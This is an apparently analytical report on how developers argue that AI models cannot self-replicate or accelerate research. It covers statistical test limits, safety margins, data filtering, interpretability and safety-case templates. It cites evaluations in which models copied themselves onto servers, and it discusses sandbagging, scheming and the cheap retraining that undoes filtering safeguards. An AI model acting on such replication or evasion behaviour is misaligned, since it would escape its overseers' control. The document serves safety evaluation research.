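AI testers can run thousands of attempts in parallel, which gives them an advantage over the aircraft engineers of the 1990s. Littlewood and Strigini's twenty-year retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), found that cheap computing had made very large tests feasible for ordinary software too. The main doubts then shifted to other questions, such as whether the test equipment and scoring could be trusted.

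Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists three things an evaluation needs: enough trials, inputs that resemble real use, and results that generalise beyond the particular inputs tested. More runs help only with the first. The formula for $p_{\max}$ assumes the other two, so it favours the developer more than it appears to.

One reason is that all the attempts usually share a harness. Suppose there is a chance $c$ that some fault in the harness makes every attempt fail, whatever the model can do. The chance of $n$ failures by a model that would otherwise succeed at rate $p$ is then

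$$c + (1-c)(1-p)^n.$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches $c$ instead of zero. If $c$ is 10%, the chance never falls to the 5% that the convention requires, so no number of failures can rule out any success rate. The developer has to reduce $c$ by reading transcripts, trying another harness or checking that a model known to have the ability passes the test. In Palisade's experiment, GPT-5.4 later succeeded with the same kind of harness, which is useful evidence that the test was possible to pass.

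Attempts based on the same task may also have related outcomes, so they can prove less than the same number of independent attempts. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of unsafe behaviour by AI agents in workplace software, has 328 test cases made from only 76 source tasks. Its designers therefore calculate uncertainty by resampling whole tasks instead of single runs. If a model failed all 328 cases and they were independent, the upper limit on its success rate would be 0.9%. If cases made from the same task always had the same outcome, there would be only 76 independent results, and the limit would be 3.9%. The right figure is usually between the two. GPT-5.1 made all its attempts on one web application with one flaw, though Air and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions.

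*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that even perfect knowledge of how a model does on the tested tasks leaves uncertainty about the untested ones. Suppose testers draw ten tasks at random from all the relevant ones and establish beyond doubt that a model can do none of them. By the same formula, it might still be able to do up to 26% of the rest. Real test sets are rarely drawn at random, and the tasks left out may include the easiest route, such as renting a server instead of breaking into one.

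Published counts can also look like counts of independent trials when they are not. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited zero or near-zero results that AI developers had reported. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, and the model could try each one 30 times. In a Gemini report, the model had between 5 and 30 tries, depending on the task. According to the audit, a reported 0% also may not mean zero successes. If a developer rounds to whole percentages, four successes in a thousand attempts become 0%.

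The last problem is that the test environment differs from the real world. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' guarantees hold only if measured success rates are at least as high as those in real use, and they stress that the test does not check this. That requirement can fail even when the average rates match. In their example, a hidden condition holds in some fraction of cases, say 10%, and every attempt succeeds when it holds and fails when it doesn't. An evaluator who assumed the attempts were independent would expect the system to complete two steps in two attempts 1% of the time, but it would actually do so 10% of the time. A common software version or a carelessly configured network could be such a condition, because a system that gets past one obstacle there will probably get past the next.

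### How a prior belief changes the conclusion

To estimate how likely it is that a model can do a task, a tester needs both the test results and a prior, which is the probability they would have given before seeing those results. A limit of 6.2% therefore does not mean that the true rate is 95% likely to be lower.

Suppose a model is either wholly unable to replicate or would succeed in 10% of attempts, and a tester thinks the two equally likely. The model then fails 47 times. An unable model always does this, while an able one does it with probability $0.9^{47}$, or 0.7%. Bayes' theorem gives

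$$P(\text{able} \mid 47 \text{ failures}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.007}{0.5 \times 0.007 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.7\%.$$

If there is also a 10% chance of a shared fault in the test, an able model produces 47 failures with probability $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.007$, or about 10.6%, and the answer rises to 9.6%. Other prior beliefs lead to quite different conclusions from the same failures:

| Belief beforehand that the model is able | Belief afterwards, sound test | Belief afterwards, 10% chance of a shared fault |
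|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 9.6% |
| 80% | 2.8% | 30% |

A prior of 5% might suit a small model that often makes mistakes in ordinary programming, and its developer hardly needed this test. A prior of 80% might suit a new frontier model whose closest competitor already replicates in the same test. Because of the possible fault, a million more failures would lower the 30% only to 29%, so the frontier model's developer needs a better test.

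Littlewood and Strigini drew a similar lesson for software. They argued that someone who wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only a thousand, essentially has to believe the claim before the test begins. They insisted that this belief needs its own scientific basis, and doubted that a good development method was enough. For an AI model, the basis could be its size, its training or its performance on other tasks. The developer has to put that evidence in the safety case, where others can dispute it.

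A developer may report the upper limit instead of using a prior belief, which seems cautious. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that this caution can backfire when somebody uses the limit in a further calculation, and that stating one's beliefs candidly is better. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine several limits.

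Suppose a model fails all 300 attempts at each of ten routes to replication. The upper limit on its success rate is about 1% for each route, and the limit on the sum of the ten rates is also about 1%. Adding the separate limits would give 10%, but if the rates added up to 10%, the chance of 3,000 failures would be less than one in a trillion. An evaluator who added the limits would make a model tested on ten routes look ten times as dangerous as one tested on a single route, which would discourage thorough testing.

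### Easier tasks as a safety margin

Testers can learn more from each failure by making the task easier. Suppose a model that has reached the threshold would pass an easier task 90% of the time but the full task only 5% of the time. Three failures in a row at the easier task would then be about as unlikely for such a model as 135 in a row at the full one.

Kaur makes the same point about tests for harmful output. How much a failed test proves depends on how much more often the test succeeds against a dangerous model than against a safe one. If it succeeds equally often against both, its failure is no evidence of safety. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a test succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failure of that test is as much evidence of safety as a model answering about 4,400 benchmark prompts without misbehaving, when a dangerous model would misbehave on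 one prompt in a thousand and a safe one half as often.

To leave a safety margin, the developer therefore tests the model on a series of tasks easier than the threshold requires and claims inability only if the model fails those too. Clymer and colleagues suggest using both easier versions of the dangerous task and its separate components, ideally on a continuous scale so that the developer can see the margin shrink.

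For replication, the series of tests could start with copying files, then move on to undefended servers and finally to defended ones. A developer can claim a larger safety margin if its model fails earlier in the series.

Under this rule, if copying the parameters had been one of the easier tasks, nobody could have claimed that GPT-5 or GPT-5.1 lacked the ability, because both did it at least 20 times. The warning was even clearer with Claude Opus 4.5, which started a copy in 26 of 37 attempts, three months before Opus 4.6 succeeded most of the time.

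Under this rule, some harmless models will pass the easier tasks, and their developers will have to run harder tests or rely on safeguards instead. This is usually better than clearing a dangerous model, but the inability argument becomes useless if the series begins with tasks any model can do.

A margin also assumes that a model failing an easy task will fail harder ones. Littlewood and Strigini explain why engineers can rely on a similar assumption for physical structures but not for software. A bridge that holds under twice its normal load will hold under the normal load because stress varies continuously. A program may handle a heavy load and then fail on one unusual combination of inputs, so engineers often have no single kind of stress to measure a margin against.

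AI models can be uneven in the same way, as a small example in Palisade's records shows. When copies of Qwen3.5-122B attacked a second server, 107 of 114 gained full control of it, although only 90 had logged in, which was supposed to be the previous step. The server's flaw let the model skip the login, so failing to log in would have been no evidence that the model could not take control. Before relying on a series of tasks, a developer should check in earlier results whether models that fail the easier tasks ever pass the harder ones.

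### When the claim expires

A safety margin can disappear if people find better ways to use the same model or if the developer replaces it with a stronger one, and these two cases need separate calculations.

For the same model, let $M$ be the ratio between the threshold and the best measured performance, and let $G$ be the largest factor by which better elicitation is likely to raise that performance while the model is in use. The claim holds as long as

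$$M > G.$$

Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours and the model's measured horizon is 5 hours, so $M$ is 8. On hacking tasks, UK AISI raised the horizon of the strongest models sevenfold just by giving them more tokens. If the developer had tested with the smaller token budget, the same gain would take this model to 35 hours, and a harness that added another 15% would take it past the threshold. The developer should therefore try the known methods before measuring the margin, so that $G$ only has to cover methods nobody has thought of yet.

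The period $G$ has to cover depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model. Clymer and colleagues propose that a safety case cover a fixed period, after which the developer has to justify the system again. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so for such a model the period has no end.

For a successor, the question is how quickly new models improve. If their time horizon doubles every $D$ months, a margin of $M$ lasts

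$$T = D \log_2 M$$

months. An eightfold margin is three doublings. The next table uses METR's doubling time for 2019 to 2025, the rate of about four months that several later estimates give, and the 89 days that METR measured in January 2026 for the period since 2024.

| Doubling time | Twofold margin lasts | Fourfold margin lasts | Eightfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 21 months |
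| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 89 days | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |

These periods run from when testers measure the model to when the trend reaches the threshold, so the developer has to subtract the time spent finishing the tests and reviewing the case. It would also be sensible to stop relying on the margin before it runs out. A developer who wants to keep a twofold margin can rely on an eightfold one for eight months at the middle rate, or six at the fastest.

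Subtracting the elicitation gains from the successor's margin as well would count some of them twice. Testers adopt better harnesses as they appear, so the measured trend already includes some of those gains.

Both calculations assume fairly smooth improvement, but Palisade's results did not improve smoothly. One way to compare them with the margin is by their odds, the ratio of successes to failures. Claude's odds rose 21-fold in three months, from 6:31 with Opus 4.5 to 29:7 with Opus 4.6. GPT-5.1's odds were at most about 1:28, using the upper limit of 3.5%, and GPT-5.4's were 1:2, a rise of at least 14-fold in four months.

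On METR's time-horizon curve, the odds of success are proportional to $h^{\beta}$, where $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness. If $\beta$ is 1, each of these jumps in the odds means the horizon grew by the same factor, and either jump would use up an eightfold margin in a single release.

The change in general ability was probably smaller. A curve for one task can be much steeper than a curve fitted to many different tasks, because the model either has the few skills the task needs or lacks them. If $\beta$ were 4.4, doubling the horizon would multiply the odds of success by 21. The jumps are therefore consistent with a smooth trend in general ability, but that does little to support a developer's claim about the task itself.

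Changing the harness can have the same effect on a single model. The Naptime harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's first-attempt success rate from 5% to 71%, which multiplied its odds of success by about 47. An eightfold margin might not have been enough to cover that increase either.

A past record of failures is no better as a guide to the next model. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded in all $n$ of its past projects. An observer with no other information should give the next project a chance of

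$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

of succeeding too. If we count a model's failure to replicate as a success for safety, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 make $n$ equal to 2, and the chance that the next model also fails is three quarters. Even that is too high, because the formula assumes that the chance stays the same from one project to the next, whereas developers work to make each model more capable. The dates in the table are therefore the latest at which a claim might expire. Each new model needs its own tests, even if its predecessor's margin should still have months to run.

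### Forecasting successes that nobody has seen

Testers can sometimes estimate how likely a rare success is without waiting for one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mainly at Anthropic, developed a method for this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each query, the model has a definite probability of producing the dangerous behaviour, even if it is tiny. Testers can often calculate this probability from the probabilities the model assigns to given texts.

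The risk in a large deployment comes mostly from the few queries most likely to produce the dangerous behavior. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. If $q$ is the highest probability expected among $n$ queries, then $\log(-\log q)$ falls roughly linearly as $\log n$ rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest values in a small test and extended it to larger $n$.

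Suppose the most dangerous query in a hundred has a $10^{-6}$ probability of producing a dangerous answer, and the most dangerous in a thousand has a probability of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst query in 10,000 has a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A test of a thousand queries would probably have produced no dangerous answers.

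In experiments on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries was too low 72% of the time. A tenfold error is large for a safety case, but a forecast with that error is still far more informative than knowing only that no test attempt succeeded.

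The method has limits that matter for inability arguments. It assumes that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries, and the experiments did not include attackers who adapt to the model's replies. Each forecast depends on ten values, so an unlucky test set can skew it. The method also measures how often a model reveals something or behaves in a certain way, which is closer to testing safeguards than testing ability.

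For research help, testers might adapt this method by estimating how likely a model is to produce a correct answer that it usually misses. Replication is harder because success takes hundreds of actions whose results depend on other machines, so there is no single text whose probability testers could calculate. They would have to run each starting situation many times and count the successes. If every count is zero, they can't fit a line and can only forecast from the earlier stages that the model sometimes completes. For GPT-5.1, that would have meant predicting the final stage from one attempt.

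## Arguing from how the system is built

Testers can miss an ability that a system has, however often they run it. A developer might avoid this problem by arguing from how the system is built, for example the kind of output it produces, its size or its training data. Every such argument fails under some conditions, so a good way to compare them is by how hard those conditions are to create. An argument that fails when somebody pastes a document into a prompt is much weaker than one that fails only after a training run costing millions.

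### Narrow function

A protein-structure predictor takes a sequence of amino acids and returns the positions of atoms. It produces no text and issues no commands, so we can tell from its design, without repeated testing, that it cannot rent a server or copy a file. This is about as close as an AI system gets to being inherently unable to replicate. The argument would fail only if someone turned the predictor into a general model, which amounts to building a new system.

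Connecting the predictor to a general agent is much easier, since a short program can pass sequences from the agent to the predictor and return the results. The agent might then replicate, but the predictor would not have helped it do so.

Narrowness is a much worse argument against research acceleration than against replication, because a predictor can speed up biology without acting itself if people or agents act on its results. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) write in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that specialised biological models are driving rapid advances in biotechnology and could be misused to help design dangerous pathogens. Developers typically release such models with open weights.

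Connecting a predictor to an agent can also invalidate the agent's own test results. If a general model is bad at predicting the effects of mutations, its developer might cite this as evidence that it cannot speed up weapons-relevant biology. That evidence is weak if the model can call a free predictor that does the task well. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of part of the EU's Code of Practice, lists access to other AI models as a possible source of risk. The Code applies only to general-purpose models, so it does not cover the predictor. A safety case for a general agent should therefore include tests with the best specialised tools its users can get.

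### Small size

Clymer and colleagues use GPT-2 as their example of a system that is obviously too weak. Its safety margin is large because it performs so badly. Its small size, at most 1.5 billion parameters, only helps to explain the poor performance.

Models of modest size now perform much better than they used to. The most successful open-weight model that Air and colleagues tested had 27 billion parameters, so a rule that exempted every model below 30 billion would have exempted it. In Anthropic's study of household devices, even a 9-billion-parameter model could do one of the steps of replication.

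It is also unclear which parameters such a rule should count. One of the models that never produced a working copy, Qwen3.5-35B, has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. It is larger than the successful 27-billion-parameter model in total parameters but much smaller in parameters used per token.

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, a manuscript submitted to a journal, Hintze (2026) asked 34 models to write a program that would train a small language model to reproduce the same program. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two open-weight models with 27 and 31 billion parameters, but another 27-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter model failed. Size did not cleanly separate the models that succeeded from those that failed. Most models had only one conversation, so their failures are weak evidence, but the models with up to 8 billion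 parameters had ten each and all failed.

Such results are more damaging to a rule about all small models than to a claim about one of them. Any developer can disprove the rule by training one sufficiently good small model. But training a better 9-billion-parameter model in 2026 does not make one from 2024 more capable, so disproving a claim about the older model would require retraining it or building it a better harness. The newer model does show that nine billion parameters are enough for the ability, which makes it more plausible that retraining would work.

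### Why bare copying cannot be the test

If replication meant only copying, no limit on a system's size could rule it out. Hintze built a network with 10,761 weights, which would be about 43 kilobytes at four bytes per weight. It had memorised a text of about 2,000 characters, most of it a program. In each generation, software that Hintze calls "the box" prompted the network and ran its output as a program. The program loaded the network's weights, changed a few at random and saved the result as a child, which then went through the same cycle.

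Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. At the highest rate, most populations died out, but in twelve the program lost its instruction to change the weights, and the networks kept making exact copies of themselves.

A threshold based only on copying would be useless, because this network would exceed it and can do almost nothing else. The box supplied the computer, the prompt and the file to copy, and it ran the program. The network could not have found a second computer or handled a file with a different name.

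A replication test therefore has to specify what the environment supplies, and an argument based on the system's small size should be about whether the system can obtain machines and keep copies running on them.

Hintze's work also supports a narrower inability claim. A model that cannot access its own parameters might try to train a copy of itself from its own outputs. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. After about two days on a data-centre processor, the copy recovered only about a third of the original's margin over chance on benchmarks. Copying a frontier model this way would take far more resources, so the developer of a closed model has good reason to discount this route as long as the model's parameters are secure.

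Qwen3-0.6B was too small to write the program for this process, but Hintze overcame this barrier by fine-tuning it to reproduce a program that a larger model had written.

### Training compute

Regulators sometimes use training compute as a proxy for ability, as the EU does with its cut-off of $10^{25}$ operations. A common estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in training. Hintze uses this formula for Qwen3-0.6B, which Alibaba trained on about 36 trillion tokens, and gets a figure on the order of $10^{23}$. If a model with 27 billion parameters had the same amount of training data, the total would be about $5.8 \times 10^{24}$. A model of the size that replicated in Palisade's test could therefore be below the EU's cut-off.

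The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter have the opposite worry, according to a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. They wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, but estimates suggest that hundreds of models will exceed $10^{25}$ operations within a few years. They want the Commission to update the cut-off and consider measures related to capability.

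Both worries can be justified at once, because a model can use a lot of compute and still be far behind the frontier, and a model just below the cut-off can already have a specific dangerous ability.

A cut-off also becomes less reliable as training methods improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example of research progress, a cut-off of $10^{25}$ has to fall to $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ after one year and $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ after two to exclude the same abilities. Developers can also train small models on the outputs of larger ones, as Alibaba did for the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B, and the formula leaves out the compute that went into the larger models.

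As with size, the rule can fail even if nobody changes the model. A cut-off is useful for deciding with little effort which models to test first, but being below it is poor evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

### Missing knowledge

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing the relevant documents from the data before training (data filtering). A developer can also try to train a finished model to lose knowledge it already has (unlearning).

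O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, compared filtering training data with methods applied after training. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For the most strictly filtered version, they removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage for containing terms related to biological threats. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge but no better than chance on one form of a biology test. The main alternative was circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful topics no longer produce their usual internal activity.

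Two later studies tested variations. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. They filtered the data and also interrupted ordinary training with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Each team then retrained its models to see how long the effect would last:

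| Safeguard | Model | Result of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Methods applied after training | Various language models | Undone within several hundred steps or fewer |
| Filtered text | 6.9 billion parameters | Substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens |
| Filtered text and active suppression | 1 billion parameters | Over 20 times as many tokens needed as with filtering alone |
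| Filtered protein sequences | 3 billion parameters | Undone for $47 to $79 |

Methods applied after training work poorly because they usually leave the ability in the model. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier researchers who found that fine-tuning tends to add a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain. Even retraining on text unrelated to biology quickly undid circuit breaking, while models trained on filtered data still lacked the knowledge. This evidence supports Clymer and colleagues' decision to list unlearning among control arguments rather than inability arguments.

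The cost of undoing a filter is less certain. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one retraining run like those in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $50, and conclude that anyone could reverse the filter for less than $100. But O'Brien and colleagues found that the filter still substantially resisted that much retraining, so a full reversal might cost much more. The run used only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, so a longer attack could still be small by comparison. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) says that restoring filtered content is reasonably efficient for a developer but still quite expensive for an adversary.

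Whatever the exact figure, the attack costs far less than training a frontier model. A twentyfold increase like the one Glarou and Jaggi found would raise the cost of a $100 attack to $2,000. The cost does rise with model size. In the protein study, recovering the lost performance took three to six times as much compute for the largest model as for one about a fifth of its size.

Data and skill may be greater obstacles than money. Maiwald and colleagues could train the removed sequences back in because they already had them, but they note that some attackers lack both a suitable dataset and the expertise to retrain a model. Filtering may therefore protect better against novices than we would expect from the prices.

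Retraining is often unnecessary, however, because the missing knowledge can be supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used another model to help write 1,000 biology questions, then gave their models the research abstracts containing the answers. The models trained on filtered data did well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence they tested withstood retraining combined with supplied text. If a model has internet access, a search may be enough to defeat an argument that relies on the model lacking knowledge.

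O'Brien and colleagues argue that people who can find a text can read it themselves, so the model provides little uplift. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a long project, where a model might find hundreds of papers, compare them and explain the results to somebody who could not follow the originals.

Filters can also work unevenly. In one of Maiwald and colleagues' largest filtered models, a single family of viruses accounted for about 78% of the lost performance at predicting viral sequences. Performance at predicting the effects of mutations hardly fell for some other families. The models could probably infer much of the missing information from related proteins. A developer therefore still has to test a filtered model, but the filter gives some reason to believe that its failures reflect a real lack of knowledge.

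Filtering training data does little to limit a system's ability to replicate or do AI research. Both rely mostly on ordinary programming and system administration knowledge, which a developer could not remove without ruining the product. A harness can also look up missing knowledge, as it did for Guan and colleagues' worm.

### Resemblance to an accepted model

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a provider can rely on a model's resemblance to an earlier one. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a copy of the safety chapter dated July 10, 2025, sets out the conditions. The earlier model has to qualify as a "safe reference model" for the risk in question:

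- It was on the market before the chapter appeared, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report.
- The provider can see enough of its architecture, abilities and safeguards, which the Code assumes for the provider's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three further conditions:

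- The provider does not foresee a materially different way for it to cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- The provider knows of no difference that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

The July copy gives architecture and affordances as examples of relevant differences. The Future of Life Institute's copy leaves out these examples but specifies that the benchmarks must cover both general and risk-specific abilities. In both versions, the provider must allow a safety margin wide enough for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. The provider of a qualifying model can skip outside evaluation and does not have to publish a summary of its report on the model.

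The main weakness of arguing from resemblance is that the new model inherits only the argument that supported the first one. If the first model was acceptable because of its safeguards, the new one inherits a control argument. If the first model qualified because it was already on the market, it may never have been fully assessed. Years of harmless use are some evidence, but they may reflect a lack of inclination or opportunity to cause harm.

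The comparison can also miss a specific strength, such as Claude Haiku 5.5's skill at predicting the properties of biological sequences. Benchmarks of risk-specific abilities reduce this problem only if they include a task that tests that strength.

A single relevant difference, or new evidence against the reference model, is enough to break the argument. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. Six months is reasonable for a closed model that the provider can withdraw, but an open-weight model may have spread widely by then. The Code seems to prevent small increases from adding up over several generations, since a newer model cannot become a reference until it has completed the full assessment itself.

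### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. If researchers find a mechanism for some task, that is good evidence of an ability, even if the model has failed every test. Failing to find one does not show that the ability is absent, because it may take a form they did not look for. Testing has the same asymmetry, though the two methods can miss different things.

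A negative result is more informative when the same test is also run on a model that has the ability. Maiwald and colleagues made this comparison using probes, simple programs that predict an answer from a model's internal activity, in this case which distant parts of a protein touch each other. On viral proteins, the probes were 2.8 percentage points less accurate with the largest filtered model than with its unfiltered counterpart. This suggests that some information was missing from the filtered model, not just suppressed in its output. But a drop of 2.8 points falls far short of showing that the model had no information about viral proteins.

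O'Brien and colleagues instead altered their models' internal activity to try to force out correct answers. This worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, but not on questions where the model could not compare the options. They suspect the alterations taught the models tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. An outsider who saw only the multiple-choice result might have concluded that the models had the knowledge all along.

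Facts about viruses are also an easier target than the ability to replicate, which combines planning, programming and recovery from errors. A model uses these skills in its ordinary work, so there may be no separate replication mechanism that researchers could show is missing. They would have to show that the model cannot combine these skills to replicate. Researchers might be able to trace every step of the computation in a network with 10,761 weights, but nobody can yet do this well enough to rule out an ability in a model with billions of parameters.

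Interpretability can still support an inability argument, for example when evaluators use it to check whether a model recognises that it is being tested. This support is limited at present. The auditors in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging contest did badly even though they could examine the models' internal activity.

### Proofs and their limits

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI, a research programme that aims to support safety claims with proofs. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

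Such a proof is feasible for a simple system. An engineer can prove that a heating controller only outputs temperatures between 15 and 25 degrees. Somebody could break that result only by changing the program or finding an error in the assumptions about the hardware. A proof that a general agent cannot replicate would need a world model that covers the servers the agent might reach and the flaws in their software, including undiscovered ones. An attacker could break this proof by finding one flaw that the world model left out.

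In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who also worked on that proposal, and his colleagues proposed a different approach called Scientist AI. This system would develop theories to explain observations and answer questions with probabilities, but it would have no goals and take no actions. The design makes the system less likely to try to replicate. However, if it could correctly answer which command would best advance a plan to copy a model, somebody could write a program that repeatedly sends it that question and runs the commands it returns, and the combined system would be an agent. Bengio and his colleagues also want Scientist AI to speed up science, so the design does not support a claim that it cannot accelerate research.

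A more general objection is that Rice's theorem (1953) makes proofs of this kind impossible. The theorem states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies this to whether an arbitrary model's outputs meet a standard of alignment. The same reasoning applies to whether a program ever outputs a command that copies it.

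The proof shows that such a procedure would solve another problem that Alan Turing had already proved unsolvable, namely deciding whether any given program will eventually halt. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard version. Let $q$ be a program that does output the copying command for some input. Take any program $M$ and input $w$, and build a new program $M'$ that first runs $M$ on $w$ and behaves like $q$ only if that run ends:

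$$M'(y) = \begin{cases} q(y) & \text{if } M \text{ halts on } w \\ \text{no output} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$M'$ outputs the copying command for some input exactly when $M$ halts on $w$. A procedure that could always determine whether $M'$ ever outputs the command could therefore also determine whether $M$ halts on $w$, and no procedure can do that for every $M$ and $w$.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program, but it is still possible to prove something about a particular program or a restricted class of programs, as with the heating controller. Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build guarantees into the architecture, including a guarantee that the system always halts, instead of checking arbitrary models afterwards.

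*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) notes that exact evaluation is possible for restricted architectures with fixed-length inputs. A neural network that takes inputs of fixed length and runs for a fixed number of steps is one of these. In principle, somebody could try every input, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and inputs of 1,000 tokens, there are about $10^{4{,}699}$ of them. A usable proof would have to exploit the network's structure to cover huge numbers of inputs at once. The main obstacle for such a system is therefore the amount of computation, which Rice's theorem does not address.

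A harness makes a proof even harder because it lets the model run in a loop, store notes and call other programs. A proof about one pass through the network then covers only a small part of what the system can do. Developers can restrict the harness to make a proof easier, but somebody else can build a less restricted one. Retraining changes the parameters, so a proof about an open-weight model applies only to unmodified copies.

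## Assembling the case and judging it

A developer with test results, a safety margin and perhaps an argument based on how the system is built still has to connect them to the claim that the system is safe enough. Goemans and colleagues wrote their template to show how to do this, using the example claim that a model does not significantly raise the risk of cyberattacks. The template consists of claims about the world, evidence that directly supports them, and arguments that explain why evidence or narrower claims justify a broader one. The developer starts with a claim too broad to test and breaks it down into narrower claims that have been tested.

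One way to work down from a claim is decomposition, which splits it into parts. A developer might split "the model cannot replicate" into "it cannot rent a machine and run a copy there" and "it cannot break into a machine and run a copy there". Another way is substitution, which replaces a claim with one about something similar that is easier to test. The developer might replace the claim about breaking in with "the model fails to install a working copy on our undefended test server".

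Both steps depend on further assumptions, which the template lists as side-claims. The decomposition works only if there is no third way to get a machine, and the substitution works only if a model that fails on the test server would also fail elsewhere. A defeater is a specific reason a claim might be false despite the evidence, such as a broken network connection on the test server.

The developer also has to combine the parts correctly. With these two ways of getting a machine, replication has the following structure:

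$$\text{replicate} = (\text{rent or break in}) \text{ and } (\text{run a copy}) \text{ and } (\text{keep it running}).$$

Failing either of the last two parts is enough to rule out replication, but the model fails the first part only if it can neither rent a machine nor break into one.

Reviewers found a problem of this kind in Google DeepMind's argument that its models could not cause severe harm by scheming. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the argument needed a model to lack only one of two abilities, stealth or situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances). The reviewers objected that a stealthy model without situational awareness could still cause severe harm if its prompt supplied the relevant facts, and that a model with situational awareness but no stealth could too. They recommended that DeepMind require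 models to lack both abilities, and that it narrow its main claim, which was broader than its evidence.

### The template for the two claims

Goemans and colleagues designed their template for people who use a model to attack computers, so a risk model in it names a human attacker. They set the thresholds by human skill. In their example, the model must not enable a technical non-expert to perform as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity. For replication, the actor is the model itself and there is no such ladder of attackers, so the developer has to base the threshold on what a copy needs to survive. For research, it has to find the test score at which the pace of research would double. The five steps otherwise carry over:

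| Step | Claim about replication | Claim about research | Side-claim | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | The model poses no unacceptable risk by replicating | It poses no unacceptable risk by speeding up research | Risks that are acceptable separately are acceptable together | The model helps to build a successor that can replicate |
| Risk models | It cannot get a machine and keep a copy running there | It cannot double the pace of AI research by replacing or assisting researchers | The list includes the easiest routes to harm | Somebody knows an easier route and keeps it secret |
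| Proxy tasks | It cannot install a working copy on an undefended server | It cannot reliably complete research tasks that take a person a day | A model that fails the tasks would fail in reality | The developer chose tasks that its model does badly |
| Test settings | It fails when it works alone with a good harness | It fails alone, and researchers who use it are not much faster | The settings cover the ways people will use the model | Users connect it to better specialised tools |
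| Results | It had no successes in several hundred attempts | Its time horizon is far below the threshold | The tests drew out its full ability | A fault in the harness, or sandbagging |

A case about national security would need a further branch for each field of weapons-relevant science, with its own experts and proxy tasks.

The template saves work by requiring tests of only the easiest routes to harm. As the AI Security Institute argues, a model that cannot manage these very likely cannot manage harder ones. For research acceleration, the easiest route is helping human researchers, so testing the model on its own is not enough.

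Some routes may be impossible to list in advance. Goemans and colleagues deal with new kinds of cyberattack by having the developer watch for them after release, revise the case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. A developer has to rely on this method more for replication, because there are far fewer past incidents to build a list from. Monitoring and withdrawal are safeguards, so this part of the case is a control argument even if the rest is about inability. Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters for it: harm might spread faster than anyone can respond, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

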